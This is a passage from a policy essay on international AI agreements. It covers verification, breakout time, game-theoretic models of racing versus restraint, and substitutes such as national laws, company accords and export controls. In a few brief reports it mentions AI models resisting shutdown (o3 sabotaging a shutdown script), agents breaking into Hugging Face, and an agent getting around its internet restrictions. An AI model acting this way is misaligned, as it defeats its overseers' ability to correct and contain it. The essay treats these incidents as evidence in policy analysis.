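Nuclear inspectors faced some of the same problems, and their record is better than critics of arms control often suggest. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian missiles, and bans on nuclear tests. For each type, he found no known major failure of the strongest verification system in wide use. Countries are known to have attempted at most a few serious violations under these systems, and the systems detected all of them.

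This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny and leaves out any undiscovered violations. By the one-in-twenty test used earlier for failed negotiations, catching three attempts out of three would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37 percent.

Each of these strong systems replaced a weaker one. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret program, governments gave them broader powers. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. Baker concludes that governments should build a limited system for AI early, with powers they can expand quickly if they later decide they need to. Governments might not have time to learn from an AI treaty's failures in this way, because copies of a single forbidden model could spread everywhere.

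In 2023, Baker expected AI verification to become manageable only if engineers first developed affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. He roughly estimated that inspecting data centres would cost no more than countries already accept for nuclear inspections. In more detailed work published in 2025, he and his colleagues still list much of the necessary technology as unbuilt.

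### What inspections would give away

The trade-off between detection and secrecy that limited earlier arms agreements also applies to data centres. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that monitoring would require deep access to models, data and proprietary code, which countries and companies are very unlikely to grant. They are right about part of the draft, which would require a developer planning a run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP to show inspectors all its training code and data. Inspectors could not take copies away, but they could still remember useful ideas they had seen.

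How much sensitive information inspectors need depends on what a treaty restricts. To check a limit on the number of chips, they need to know only where the chips are and how powerful they are. That information is sensitive, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. To check a cap on training, inspectors must also learn something about what the chips are doing. A rule about dangerous abilities requires them to test the model itself, which may be the most valuable thing its developer owns.

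Engineers might be able to ease this trade-off. A device that both governments had examined could compare a site's records with its declared work and report to inspectors only whether they matched. The missile-factory sensor in the INF Treaty worked on the same principle. But each government would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a way to steal data through the device or to fool it. Baker and colleagues outline possible solutions, but nobody has shown that they would withstand an attack by a major intelligence agency.

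Military and intelligence data centres are the hardest sites to check. The draft would let them use more automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors less often. That makes the treaty easier to sign, but it weakens the checks where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project. If both governments refused any monitoring of these sites, they would have to rely on spies to detect breaches of a cap there, however good the monitoring technology was elsewhere.

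### Would cheating be one-sided?

Dodge and Hochberg, like Koonin, think a treaty would mostly bind open societies. In July 2026 they argued that China supports AI arms control because it intends to cheat, and that the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore the rules. They also argued that verification is close to impossible because the same model can produce a legal brief, a fraudulent email and a protein design on the same day, with no change visible to an inspector. According to a note at the end of their piece, Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the section containing this verification argument.

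The argument about verification is correct for rules on how people use a model, but it doesn't apply to the chips needed to train a new one. The argument about enforcement is more serious, though its strength varies across the parts of a treaty. Satellites can see a large data centre in China about as well as one in Texas, but whistleblowers, journalists and courts are much more likely to expose a violation in the United States. A cap on the largest sites would therefore affect both countries fairly equally, while a ban on research, which depends mainly on interviews and informants, could restrain American researchers much more than Chinese ones.

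Most of Dodge and Hochberg's historical evidence does not concern detection. They point out that when Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, the other countries knew but lacked the will to respond, so better inspections would not have solved the problem. Whether China or the United States would want to cheat and whether the other would notice are separate questions, and a treaty needs a good answer to both.

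### Breakout time

Detection is useful only if it comes early enough for others to act. Breakout time is how long a state would need, after breaching or leaving an agreement, to reach what the agreement forbids. The warning that other countries get is

$$\text{warning time} = \text{breakout time} - \text{time to detect the breach}.$$

If a government expelled inspectors from a working data centre with 100,000 H100s, everyone would know at once, but the government could complete a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in about 12 days. The draft's timetable allows five days for an explanation and one for access to the site, which would use up half of those 12 days.

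A government that had the chips but nowhere to run them would need longer. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt site would take 12 months. With a four-month build and a 12-day run, breakout would take about four and a half months. Other countries would have about two and a half months to respond if satellites revealed the construction after two months, but less than two weeks if nobody noticed until training began.

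Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would lengthen breakout time the most. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this option because it would also end the use of existing AI, and they instead rely on monitoring and the threat of enforcement. They mention a compromise in which the United States and China each install switches that can permanently disable the other's chips. This would cut the response time to minutes, but each government would have to give its main rival the power to turn off part of its economy.

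These figures describe the time to a large training run, and nobody knows how many such runs separate today's models from superintelligence. If superintelligence would take years of further research, governments would have much more warning. If a single run were enough, a treaty that left big data centres intact would depend on stopping a violator within days.

### Leaving the agreement

States can also escape a treaty's limits legally by withdrawing. Finke compared eight treaties and found that none specifies criteria for ending the treaty altogether, although some have time limits. The treaties mainly describe how a dissatisfied member can leave. Several allow withdrawal if "extraordinary events" threaten a country's "supreme interests", which the country judges for itself. The required notice is three months for the Biological Weapons Convention, six months for the 1991 START treaty on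 long-range nuclear weapons, a year for the Paris climate agreement and two years for the Washington Naval Treaty.

Finke recommends that an AI agreement require four months' notice of withdrawal, to match the fastest data-centre construction time. He wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the treaty suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up. Without such a country, he wouldn't include a right to withdraw. The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Even after it left, other members could attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

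The draft acknowledges that these terms go beyond the precedents it identifies. A small country might comply, but the United States or China could leave and keep its chips. Strict exit terms may also discourage governments from joining, especially if they aren't sure how dangerous AI will be.

Finke suggests a five-year trial instead, which members could then extend by two years. During the five years, a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to loosen the limits. This would be easier to accept than a treaty with no end date. But at all three rates of efficiency gain considered earlier, a cap fixed at a hundredth of the necessary compute would become too loose in less than five years, so members would have to agree to tighten it before the trial ended.

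## Whether rivals would keep to an agreement

Governments might break an agreement, or never sign it, even if inspectors could catch every breach. Many people argue that competition leaves governments no choice. If China holds back, the United States gains by racing ahead, and if China races, the United States has to race to keep up. China can reason the same way, so both race, even if both would be better off if neither did.

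This argument works only if racing is the better choice in both cases, which depends on the payoffs, meaning how much each outcome is worth to each country.

### Two games that are easy to confuse

The argument above describes what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In this situation, promises not to race are useless without enforcement, because each side would break its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own.

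In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Neither has a reason to cheat on an agreement it expects the other to keep. The agreement therefore has to convince each government that the other will comply, which may be difficult, but it doesn't have to make either act against its interests.

A side that stops alone does badly in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, so people often mistake one for the other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that would be safer if everyone slowed down but risk defeat if they slow down alone. Axios calls this "the classic prisoner's dilemma", but the description fits an assurance game just as well. We can tell the games apart by asking what a company would do if it were sure that all its rivals would stop.

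### A worked example

Suppose two evenly matched countries are each deciding whether to race to superintelligence. The values that follow are invented. Winning the race without a catastrophe is worth 100 to a country, and losing it without one is worth 0. If both hold back, each gets 80, because they keep most of the benefits of AI. A catastrophe is worth −400 to each, whoever causes it.

Let $q$ be the chance that a country racing alone causes a catastrophe. Racing alone is then worth

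$$100(1-q) - 400q = 100 - 500q.$$

Holding back together is worth 80, so it beats racing alone once $q$ is above 4 percent.

Now let $q$ be 10 percent. If both countries race, they take fewer precautions and the risk rises to 15 percent. Each has an even chance of winning, so the prize is worth 50 to each on average. The table shows what one country gets.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
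| **Country holds back** | 80 | −40 |
| **Country races** | 50 | −17.5 |

This is an assurance game. Against a rival that holds back, restraint is better by 30 points. Against a rival that races, restraint is worse by 22.5 points, because the country gives up its chance of winning and still suffers if the rival causes a catastrophe. If $p$ is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint pays when

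$$80p - 40(1-p) > 50p - 17.5(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above about 43 percent.

The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of risk, assuming throughout that a race between two countries is 1.5 times as dangerous as one country racing alone.

| Risk if one country races | Risk if both race | How sure a country must be that its rival will hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | Racing is better even if it is certain |
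| 5% | 7.5% | 88% |
| 10% | 15% | 43% |
| 15% | 22.5% | 14% |
| 20% | 30% | Holding back is better even if the rival is certain to race |

Only the first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Many prominent estimates of the danger would put the world in a lower row. Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and Yoshua Bengio, who said 20 percent. But these are guesses about AI in general rather than about one country's race, and neither man runs a government. LeCun, who thinks people greatly overstate the dangers, would presumably choose the first row.

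The other payoffs matter too. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that Trump has said "whoever wins AI, wins", and that Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". If they mean this, losing the race is worth much less than 0 to them. If it is worth −100, a country facing the 10 percent risk would need to be 70 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

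Inspections make an agreement easier to keep. If inspectors have an 80 percent chance of catching a cheat early enough for the honest country to join the race on equal terms, cheating on a rival that holds back is worth −4 instead of 50. A country then needs to be only about 5 percent sure that its rival will hold back for holding back to be its own better choice. Even at the 2 percent risk, a 19 percent chance of timely detection is enough to make holding back the better response to a rival that does the same. These figures probably overstate the benefit of inspections, because a country that had honestly shrunk its research teams and data centres would not rejoin the race on equal terms.

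### A leader and a laggard

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar game in which one country may be ahead. Each country either pauses or races, and a racer that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The paper identifies four possible "worlds". In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both countries race. Trust is the assurance game. In Safe Harmony, both countries pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

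Which world the countries are in depends mainly on the ratio of the harm from a catastrophe to the benefit of winning. If the countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about who would win (0.1 on the paper's scale), the formulas give Preemption up to a ratio of 1.6, Trust between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony above 8.9. The worked example used a ratio of 4.

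A large lead changes this. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, it prefers to pause once the ratio passes 1.4, whatever the laggard does. The laggard keeps racing until the ratio reaches 3.6, even if the leader has paused. In this model, then, the leader is easier to persuade to pause than the laggard, whereas people who say that the United States can't risk slowing down usually assume that the leader has the most to lose.

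In the model, however, a country that pauses can still win, more slowly and with no risk of catastrophe, so the results apply better to a slowdown for safety than to an indefinite halt. Roussel and colleagues also treat each country as a single decision-maker, though they acknowledge that an American president has to think about the next election. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

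They also argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, which would move the world towards Trust. One of their main examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But Trump rescinded that order as one of his first acts in office, as Arbel and Tokson point out, so governments' concern about catastrophe can also fall.

### When the two governments disagree about the danger

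Suppose Washington puts $q$ at 10 percent and Beijing puts it at 2 percent. Beijing will race even if it is sure that Washington will hold back. Washington would prefer that neither raced, but if it knows Beijing will race, it will race too, so the less worried government determines the outcome.

Governments can also misjudge each other. Both might privately put the danger at 10 percent and still race because each thinks the other puts it at 2 percent. Or suppose Washington sees a 60 percent chance that Beijing takes the danger seriously and, if so, a 70 percent chance that it will hold back. Together these give a 42 percent chance that Beijing will hold back, just short of the 43 percent Washington needs to hold back itself.

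Campaigners for a ban accept that leaders' beliefs about the risk would decide whether countries complied. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that a country might be reckless enough to build superintelligence if it saw a 95 percent chance of great power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. It argues that the real odds are far worse and that no leader who understood them would want to race. If leaders came to share that view, they would probably comply. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials might tolerate even "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival, an attitude the warning compares to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

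Sharing evidence could bring the two governments' estimates closer. If OpenAI's agents can break into Hugging Face, Chinese officials may want to know whether their own companies' agents could do something similar. Rendall and colleagues also want countries to share ways to control advanced AI, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. They cite a Cold War precedent in which the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

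Sharing safety methods can also make an agreement harder to keep. If better methods cut the risk in the example from 10 percent to 2 percent, a race would be worth 36.5 to each country instead of −17.5. That is a large improvement if they were going to race anyway. But it would also turn the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement that both had wanted to keep would need enforcement.

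### Why a government might cheat

Dodge and Hochberg put the likelihood that a treaty would limit cutting-edge AI work in autocracies at "essentially zero". They say China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to avoid the obligations. China also trails in AI models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. They expect China to join an AI agreement only as far as its leaders think doing so gives them an advantage.

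China's trade record is a reason to distrust its promises. But a country that breaks a trade rule can get richer at other countries' expense, while one that loses control of a superintelligence suffers along with everyone else. Dodge and Hochberg don't weigh this difference, though their article includes evidence of the danger of losing control. In one set of tests it describes, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers told it to allow the shutdown. That China would join only for its own benefit isn't a strong objection, because in an assurance game both sides benefit from complying.

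There is also plenty of evidence that the United States would not comply. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan says the country is in a race for "global dominance". Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that if America falls behind China on AI it will fall behind everywhere, so a change of party might not change American policy much. A Chinese official deciding whether to trust Washington can't safely dismiss these statements as bluffing, even though politicians do exaggerate to win support for spending.

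Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, thinks mistrust alone would prevent a pause. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, he argues that Beijing would not pause while American companies were ahead and that Washington would not accept a freeze it couldn't verify. He favors restraints that benefit a country whatever its rival does, such as a crisis hotline and a rule that a human must authorize any use of lethal force.

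A hotline fits his description well, since neither country wants to start a war by mistake. The rule on lethal force fits it less clearly. Amir says a military whose systems can escalate without permission endangers itself first, but a military that waits for human approval may also lose to one that doesn't. According to Arbel and Tokson, Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

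### Why a government might comply

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They don't yet see the kind of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they think most of the talk of a race comes from Americans, many of them in the technology industry. They also note that the US government has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if it thought everything depended on winning.

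This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a government that was racing in secret would also avoid talking about it in public. The Commerce Department also tightened its chip restrictions again in November. Some Chinese companies are openly ambitious, too. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of the technology company Alibaba, announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But even if China is racing now, that doesn't show it would continue if the United States stopped.

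Friendly statements don't show whether a government would keep to an agreement, because one that planned to cheat would make them too. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), a report in the language of Chinese official policy, calls cooperation "the most rational choice" and criticizes export controls. Beijing or Washington would give better evidence by doing something that a cheat would avoid, such as declaring all its advanced chips or letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

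Arbel and Tokson question whether winning is worth as much as politicians think. They argue that AI competition, unlike the space race, goes on indefinitely, and that a country could make its lead permanent only by conquering or disabling its rival. They don't expect lasting commercial dominance either, because customers can easily switch between AI models. The strongest argument for a lasting lead is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow this, which would let rivals catch up once their own systems reached the same stage.

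If they are right, 100 is too high a value for winning. At 80 or less, a country in the example would rather hold back with its rival than race alone, even if racing carried no risk. If the competition had no end, each country would also have later chances to punish cheating, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. A superintelligence that gave its owner permanent control would remove those chances.

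Governments act on what they believe winning is worth, however, and they may not believe Arbel and Tokson. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller similarly warns that fear of a rival's breakthrough could provoke an attack even if the breakthrough is technically impossible. Sarah Kreps suggests in the same collection that a faster, more open race might be safer than a slow one, because the greatest danger is the long period when nobody knows what the other side has. But countries and companies in a close race have good reasons to hide their progress, so an open race might be as hard to arrange as a slowdown.

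### Rivalry between companies

Companies in the same country have a way out of a race that countries lack, because their government can make rules for all of them and punish violators. A company that might ignore a voluntary promise can therefore ask for a law that also binds its competitors.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to back international work on technical and regulatory tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but did not call for an immediate pause (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They said that "intense competitive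 pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

The letter suggests that many insiders would hold back if their rivals did, as in an assurance game. But most employees don't set company policy, and a company gives up very little by asking for tools that don't exist yet.

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the risk. He wants independent evaluators inside every frontier company, then common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress for companies in democracies, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.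 The companies would need government help with the limits because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, and that OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. Trump rejected the idea. A slowdown would also have domestic costs unrelated to China. Axios estimates that expectations about AI support roughly 40 percent of the stock market, so a president who agreed to a slowdown might see voters' savings fall before an election.

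Some critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect their position. That is a good reason to examine the rules they propose, but if the critics are right, the companies are also more likely to comply, since a company that profits from a rule has little reason to break it. Overconfidence may be a bigger obstacle to compliance. Amodei (2026) argues in a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the risks depend heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. If so, every developer can convince itself that its own $q$ is low and its rivals' is high, and conclude that it should build advanced AI first.

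### Slowing down while staying ahead of China

Amodei also wants to keep China from overtaking the United States during a slowdown. He supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation. Anthropic likewise argues that the United States is most likely to succeed in engaging China on safety if it keeps its lead in computing power.

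The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", Alberto reports. An agreement that keeps China behind may be worth much less to Beijing than the 80 in the example. If it is worth 40, Beijing will race at the 10 percent risk even when certain that Washington will hold back, because racing alone is worth 50. Chip controls would also make racing less attractive by reducing China's chance of winning, so their overall effect isn't obvious.

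The New Indian Express draws on the model by Roussel and colleagues to criticize Amodei's approach. In that model, a laggard stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, and cutting off its chips doesn't have that effect. The formulas support the criticism, since the further behind a laggard is, the worse a catastrophe has to look before it will pause. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained an overwhelming lead. Negotiators might do better by making an agreement more valuable to China, for example by offering access to the benefits of American AI, although American politicians would find that hard to defend.

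### Countries that refuse to join

The United States and China could both want an agreement and still worry about other countries. Suppose ten countries could build superintelligence and each independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back. The chance that all nine of one country's rivals hold back is $0.9^9$, or about 39 percent, which is below the 43 percent that restraint requires in the example. With only three such countries, the chance is 81 percent. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding players leaves less room for a pause.

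At present, very few countries could build frontier AI. A country that stayed out of an agreement and had no chip industry of its own would have to buy or smuggle chips, or invite a foreign company to bring them. It could offer that company a data centre beyond the reach of inspectors, hire researchers whose work was illegal in their home countries, or publish the weights of any model they produced. Each of these would threaten the agreement, but training a frontier model would still take a large cluster of chips, and the main suppliers could refuse to sell to the country.

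Members can also make joining more attractive. An AI agreement could use access to chips much as the Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions and aid. Vaynman and Volpe, who propose the "AI cartel" of states and companies in the Perry World House collection, think companies would join to earn more from government customers and to keep access to valuable markets. Amir suggests that countries such as Australia could draft neutral rules that rivals would hesitate to accept from each other.

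If all this failed, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes that members threaten military force and, as a last resort, use it. A small country facing the United States, China and several other powers would probably give in, even if its leaders thought superintelligence was safe. The threat, like the draft treaty's last resort, would be far less credible against the United States or China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which adapts mutual assured destruction to AI, suggests that the threat of cyberattacks could deter even major powers from pursuing destabilizing AI projects. Rendall and colleagues reply that cyberattacks might not stop such a project, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war over a rival's apparently harmless research.

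## Comparing the substitutes for international regulation

The claim that only a binding treaty can prevent an AI catastrophe is true only if everything short of a treaty fails, alone and in combination. Six substitutes come up most often: national laws that affect foreign companies, voluntary promises by developers, a coalition of allies that controls advanced chips, threats to sabotage a rival's project, preparation for the harm AI may do, and agreements on single uses such as nuclear launch.

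Whether a substitute for international regulation is good enough depends on the goal, because a measure that works well for one goal can be useless for another. One goal is to prevent developers from losing control of a frontier system. Another is to stop small groups, such as terrorists or criminals, from using AI to do great harm. A third is to keep the United States and China out of an arms race that could end in war.

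A substitute also has to work without the cooperation that seemed out of reach for a treaty. Someone who gives up on a treaty because Beijing will never agree can't then rely on a measure that needs Beijing's agreement. Agreements on single uses of AI fail this test by definition, because they need that cooperation too. They can replace a comprehensive treaty, but they can't show that international regulation is unnecessary, since they are a form of it.

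### Companies, states and international bodies

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort ways of governing a technology by who enforces the rules and by whether the rules apply when someone develops it, when it spreads, or when people use it. In simplified form, their options are:

| Stage | Professions and companies | States | International bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Research guidelines, as at Asilomar | Caps that each state enforces | Inspections by an international agency |
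| Spread | Norms about what to publish | Export controls and nonproliferation agreements | A single international project with a monopoly |
| Use | Professional standards | Product rules and licences | Global rules, as the World Trade Organization has for trade |

Professional norms sometimes matter a great deal. In 1940 Szilárd persuaded the physicist Louis Turner not to publish his idea for a plutonium bomb. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that could have improved drone targeting, and Google let the project lapse. It also promised not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. A second Asilomar conference, this time on AI, produced a set of principles in 2017 but no concrete restrictions. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that norms work when a profession agrees on what is acceptable and when breaking the norm brings little profit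 or power, but neither condition holds for frontier AI.

National rules work better, especially for how people use AI. If France protects its citizens' privacy and the United States doesn't, the French still benefit. National rules work less well for development, because a country that restrains its own developers may fall behind. For military AI, Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore see only four options that might work: restricting the technology to a few states that agree on how to use it, verified limits on development, an international monopoly, or dominance by one country. They consider the first the most feasible, since it leaves the leading states' power intact and requires little inspection of them.

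Keeping the number of developers small makes the world safe only if the danger eventually ends. Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. With ten developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87 percent. With two developers, it is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33 percent. If researchers learn to control the systems after three years and the danger ends, the total risk from two developers is about 11 percent. If researchers never learn, that risk reaches about 87 percent after fifty years.

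### National laws that reach abroad

A government can regulate foreign companies without asking other governments, as long as they want to do business in its territory. The United States does this by barring foreign airlines that don't meet its safety standards.

The European Union does the same with AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, wherever their developers are based. The strictest rules apply to models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Developers must test these models for serious risks, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue.

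California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers too. California's has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. They must also tell the state about the risks of models they use only internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.0025 percent of the revenue in the example. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar.

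Neither California's law nor the AI Act limits the size of the models a company may train. The AI Act also applies mainly to models that developers put on the market, so a company could largely avoid it by keeping its most dangerous system for its own research. That gap is serious because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise, not while working for a customer. The AI Act also exempts military systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that national standards often have such exemptions, and that they are hard to enforce against secretive defense establishments anyway.

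The United States could close much of the gap because its companies lead the field, but the Trump administration has moved in the opposite direction. Koonin describes a December 2025 executive order that seeks to override state AI laws, and a June 2026 order that set up voluntary federal testing of frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing. Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership. National law is therefore highly feasible for the US government, but it has chosen not to try it.

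Koonin warns that developers who find supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread their work across several countries or publish their models. Publication is a real danger, but moving would be harder than he suggests, at least for frontier training, because a company would need tens of thousands of chips abroad and the US government controls their export.

A national law has little power over developers who don't want access to the country's market. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Most of these programs presumably couldn't afford a frontier training run today, but the leading Chinese companies can come close, and neither the EU nor California can inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou.

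### What companies have promised

Voluntary commitments don't require legislation, and companies can update them as the technology changes. Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the results. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the monitoring should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain unintended access to computer systems.

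The accord has no penalties for a company that breaks its promises, and no government agency supervises it. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that the accord sets no detailed standard for what auditors must test, so an auditor could check very little and still comply with it.

The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported after a meeting on 3 December that the companies would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. It is too early to know whether the auditors will find serious problems, or what a company will do if they find one shortly before a profitable release. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding. A binding accord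 would be a form of national law, with the same reach and gaps abroad as other national laws.

Competition can lead a company to weaken its safety commitments. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This change is what one would expect from a company that is willing to stop along with its rivals but not alone.

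Later in the year, though, companies did stop some work on their own. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had suspended one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced the same month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the release of a new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions, according to Reuters.

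These pauses refute the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop on its own. They are much weaker evidence that voluntary restraint could prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI acted after its agents had caused trouble, and it also had its reputation and possible legal consequences to consider. The companies decided for themselves what to pause and when to resume. If the first clear sign of danger were a system that nobody could shut down, a pause would come too late.

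### Keeping a coalition ahead

Some people who doubt that a treaty would work want the United States and its allies to defend themselves together. In a Hoover Institution paper, the historian Philip Zelikow, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and their colleagues propose what Koonin describes as an ambitious coalition defense enterprise. Governments and companies would together assess threats from AI and develop countermeasures on a historic scale. They acknowledge that past arms control is "not a very good template for this problem".

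A coalition of this kind would have more time to prepare if it also kept advanced chips from its rivals. Export controls are appealing in large part because they don't require China's consent, though they do need help from the governments that host the suppliers, above all the Netherlands and Taiwan. The United States can pressure suppliers because chip designers around the world rely on American software, but Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that this advantage may fade as others develop alternatives.

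They also expect the owners of a technology to weaken controls over time, because companies want to sell it and governments want to help their friends. During the Cold War, Western countries ran a strict system called CoCom to keep sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc, but they replaced it with a looser arrangement soon after the war ended. The US government's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China suggests some of the same pressure. Nobody has shown how much the chip controls contributed to the seven-month lag in Chinese models.

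A lead in AI reduces the danger of losing control only if someone uses it to make AI safer. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build a healthy lead, "cash in" part of it to make its systems safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues doubt several steps of this plan. China might attack before the United States got far enough ahead, Washington might not make safety a priority, and an American monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become a dictator at home. A seven-month lead would also give American developers at most seven months for extra safety work before China caught up.

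Chip controls could also make an arms race more dangerous. They signal to Beijing that Washington wants to keep China behind, and they make Taiwan's chip factories more valuable to both governments. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

The "AI cartel" that Vaynman and Volpe propose in the Perry World House collection is meant instead to make military AI easy to tell from civilian AI. Leading states and companies would adopt watermarks, special hardware or safety protocols that marked the difference. Inspectors could then check one without seeing everything about the other, which would help move AI out of the dead zone for arms control. But an agreement among allies wouldn't make Chinese military AI easier to recognise, so the cartel could calm an arms race only if China agreed to join.

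### Threatening to sabotage a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how states could deter one another from trying to build superintelligence without signing an agreement. A government that saw a rival nearing a breakthrough could spy on the project, then disrupt it with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every government knew its own project was vulnerable to such attacks, none would expect to succeed.

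No government has publicly adopted this as its policy, so its only record is on paper. The payoffs in the earlier example give a rough idea of how strong the threat would need to be. At a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 90 to a country and joint restraint is worth 80. Let $s$ be the chance that the rival stops the project, and suppose a stopped project is worth nothing. The country does better by holding back when

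$$90(1-s) < 80,$$

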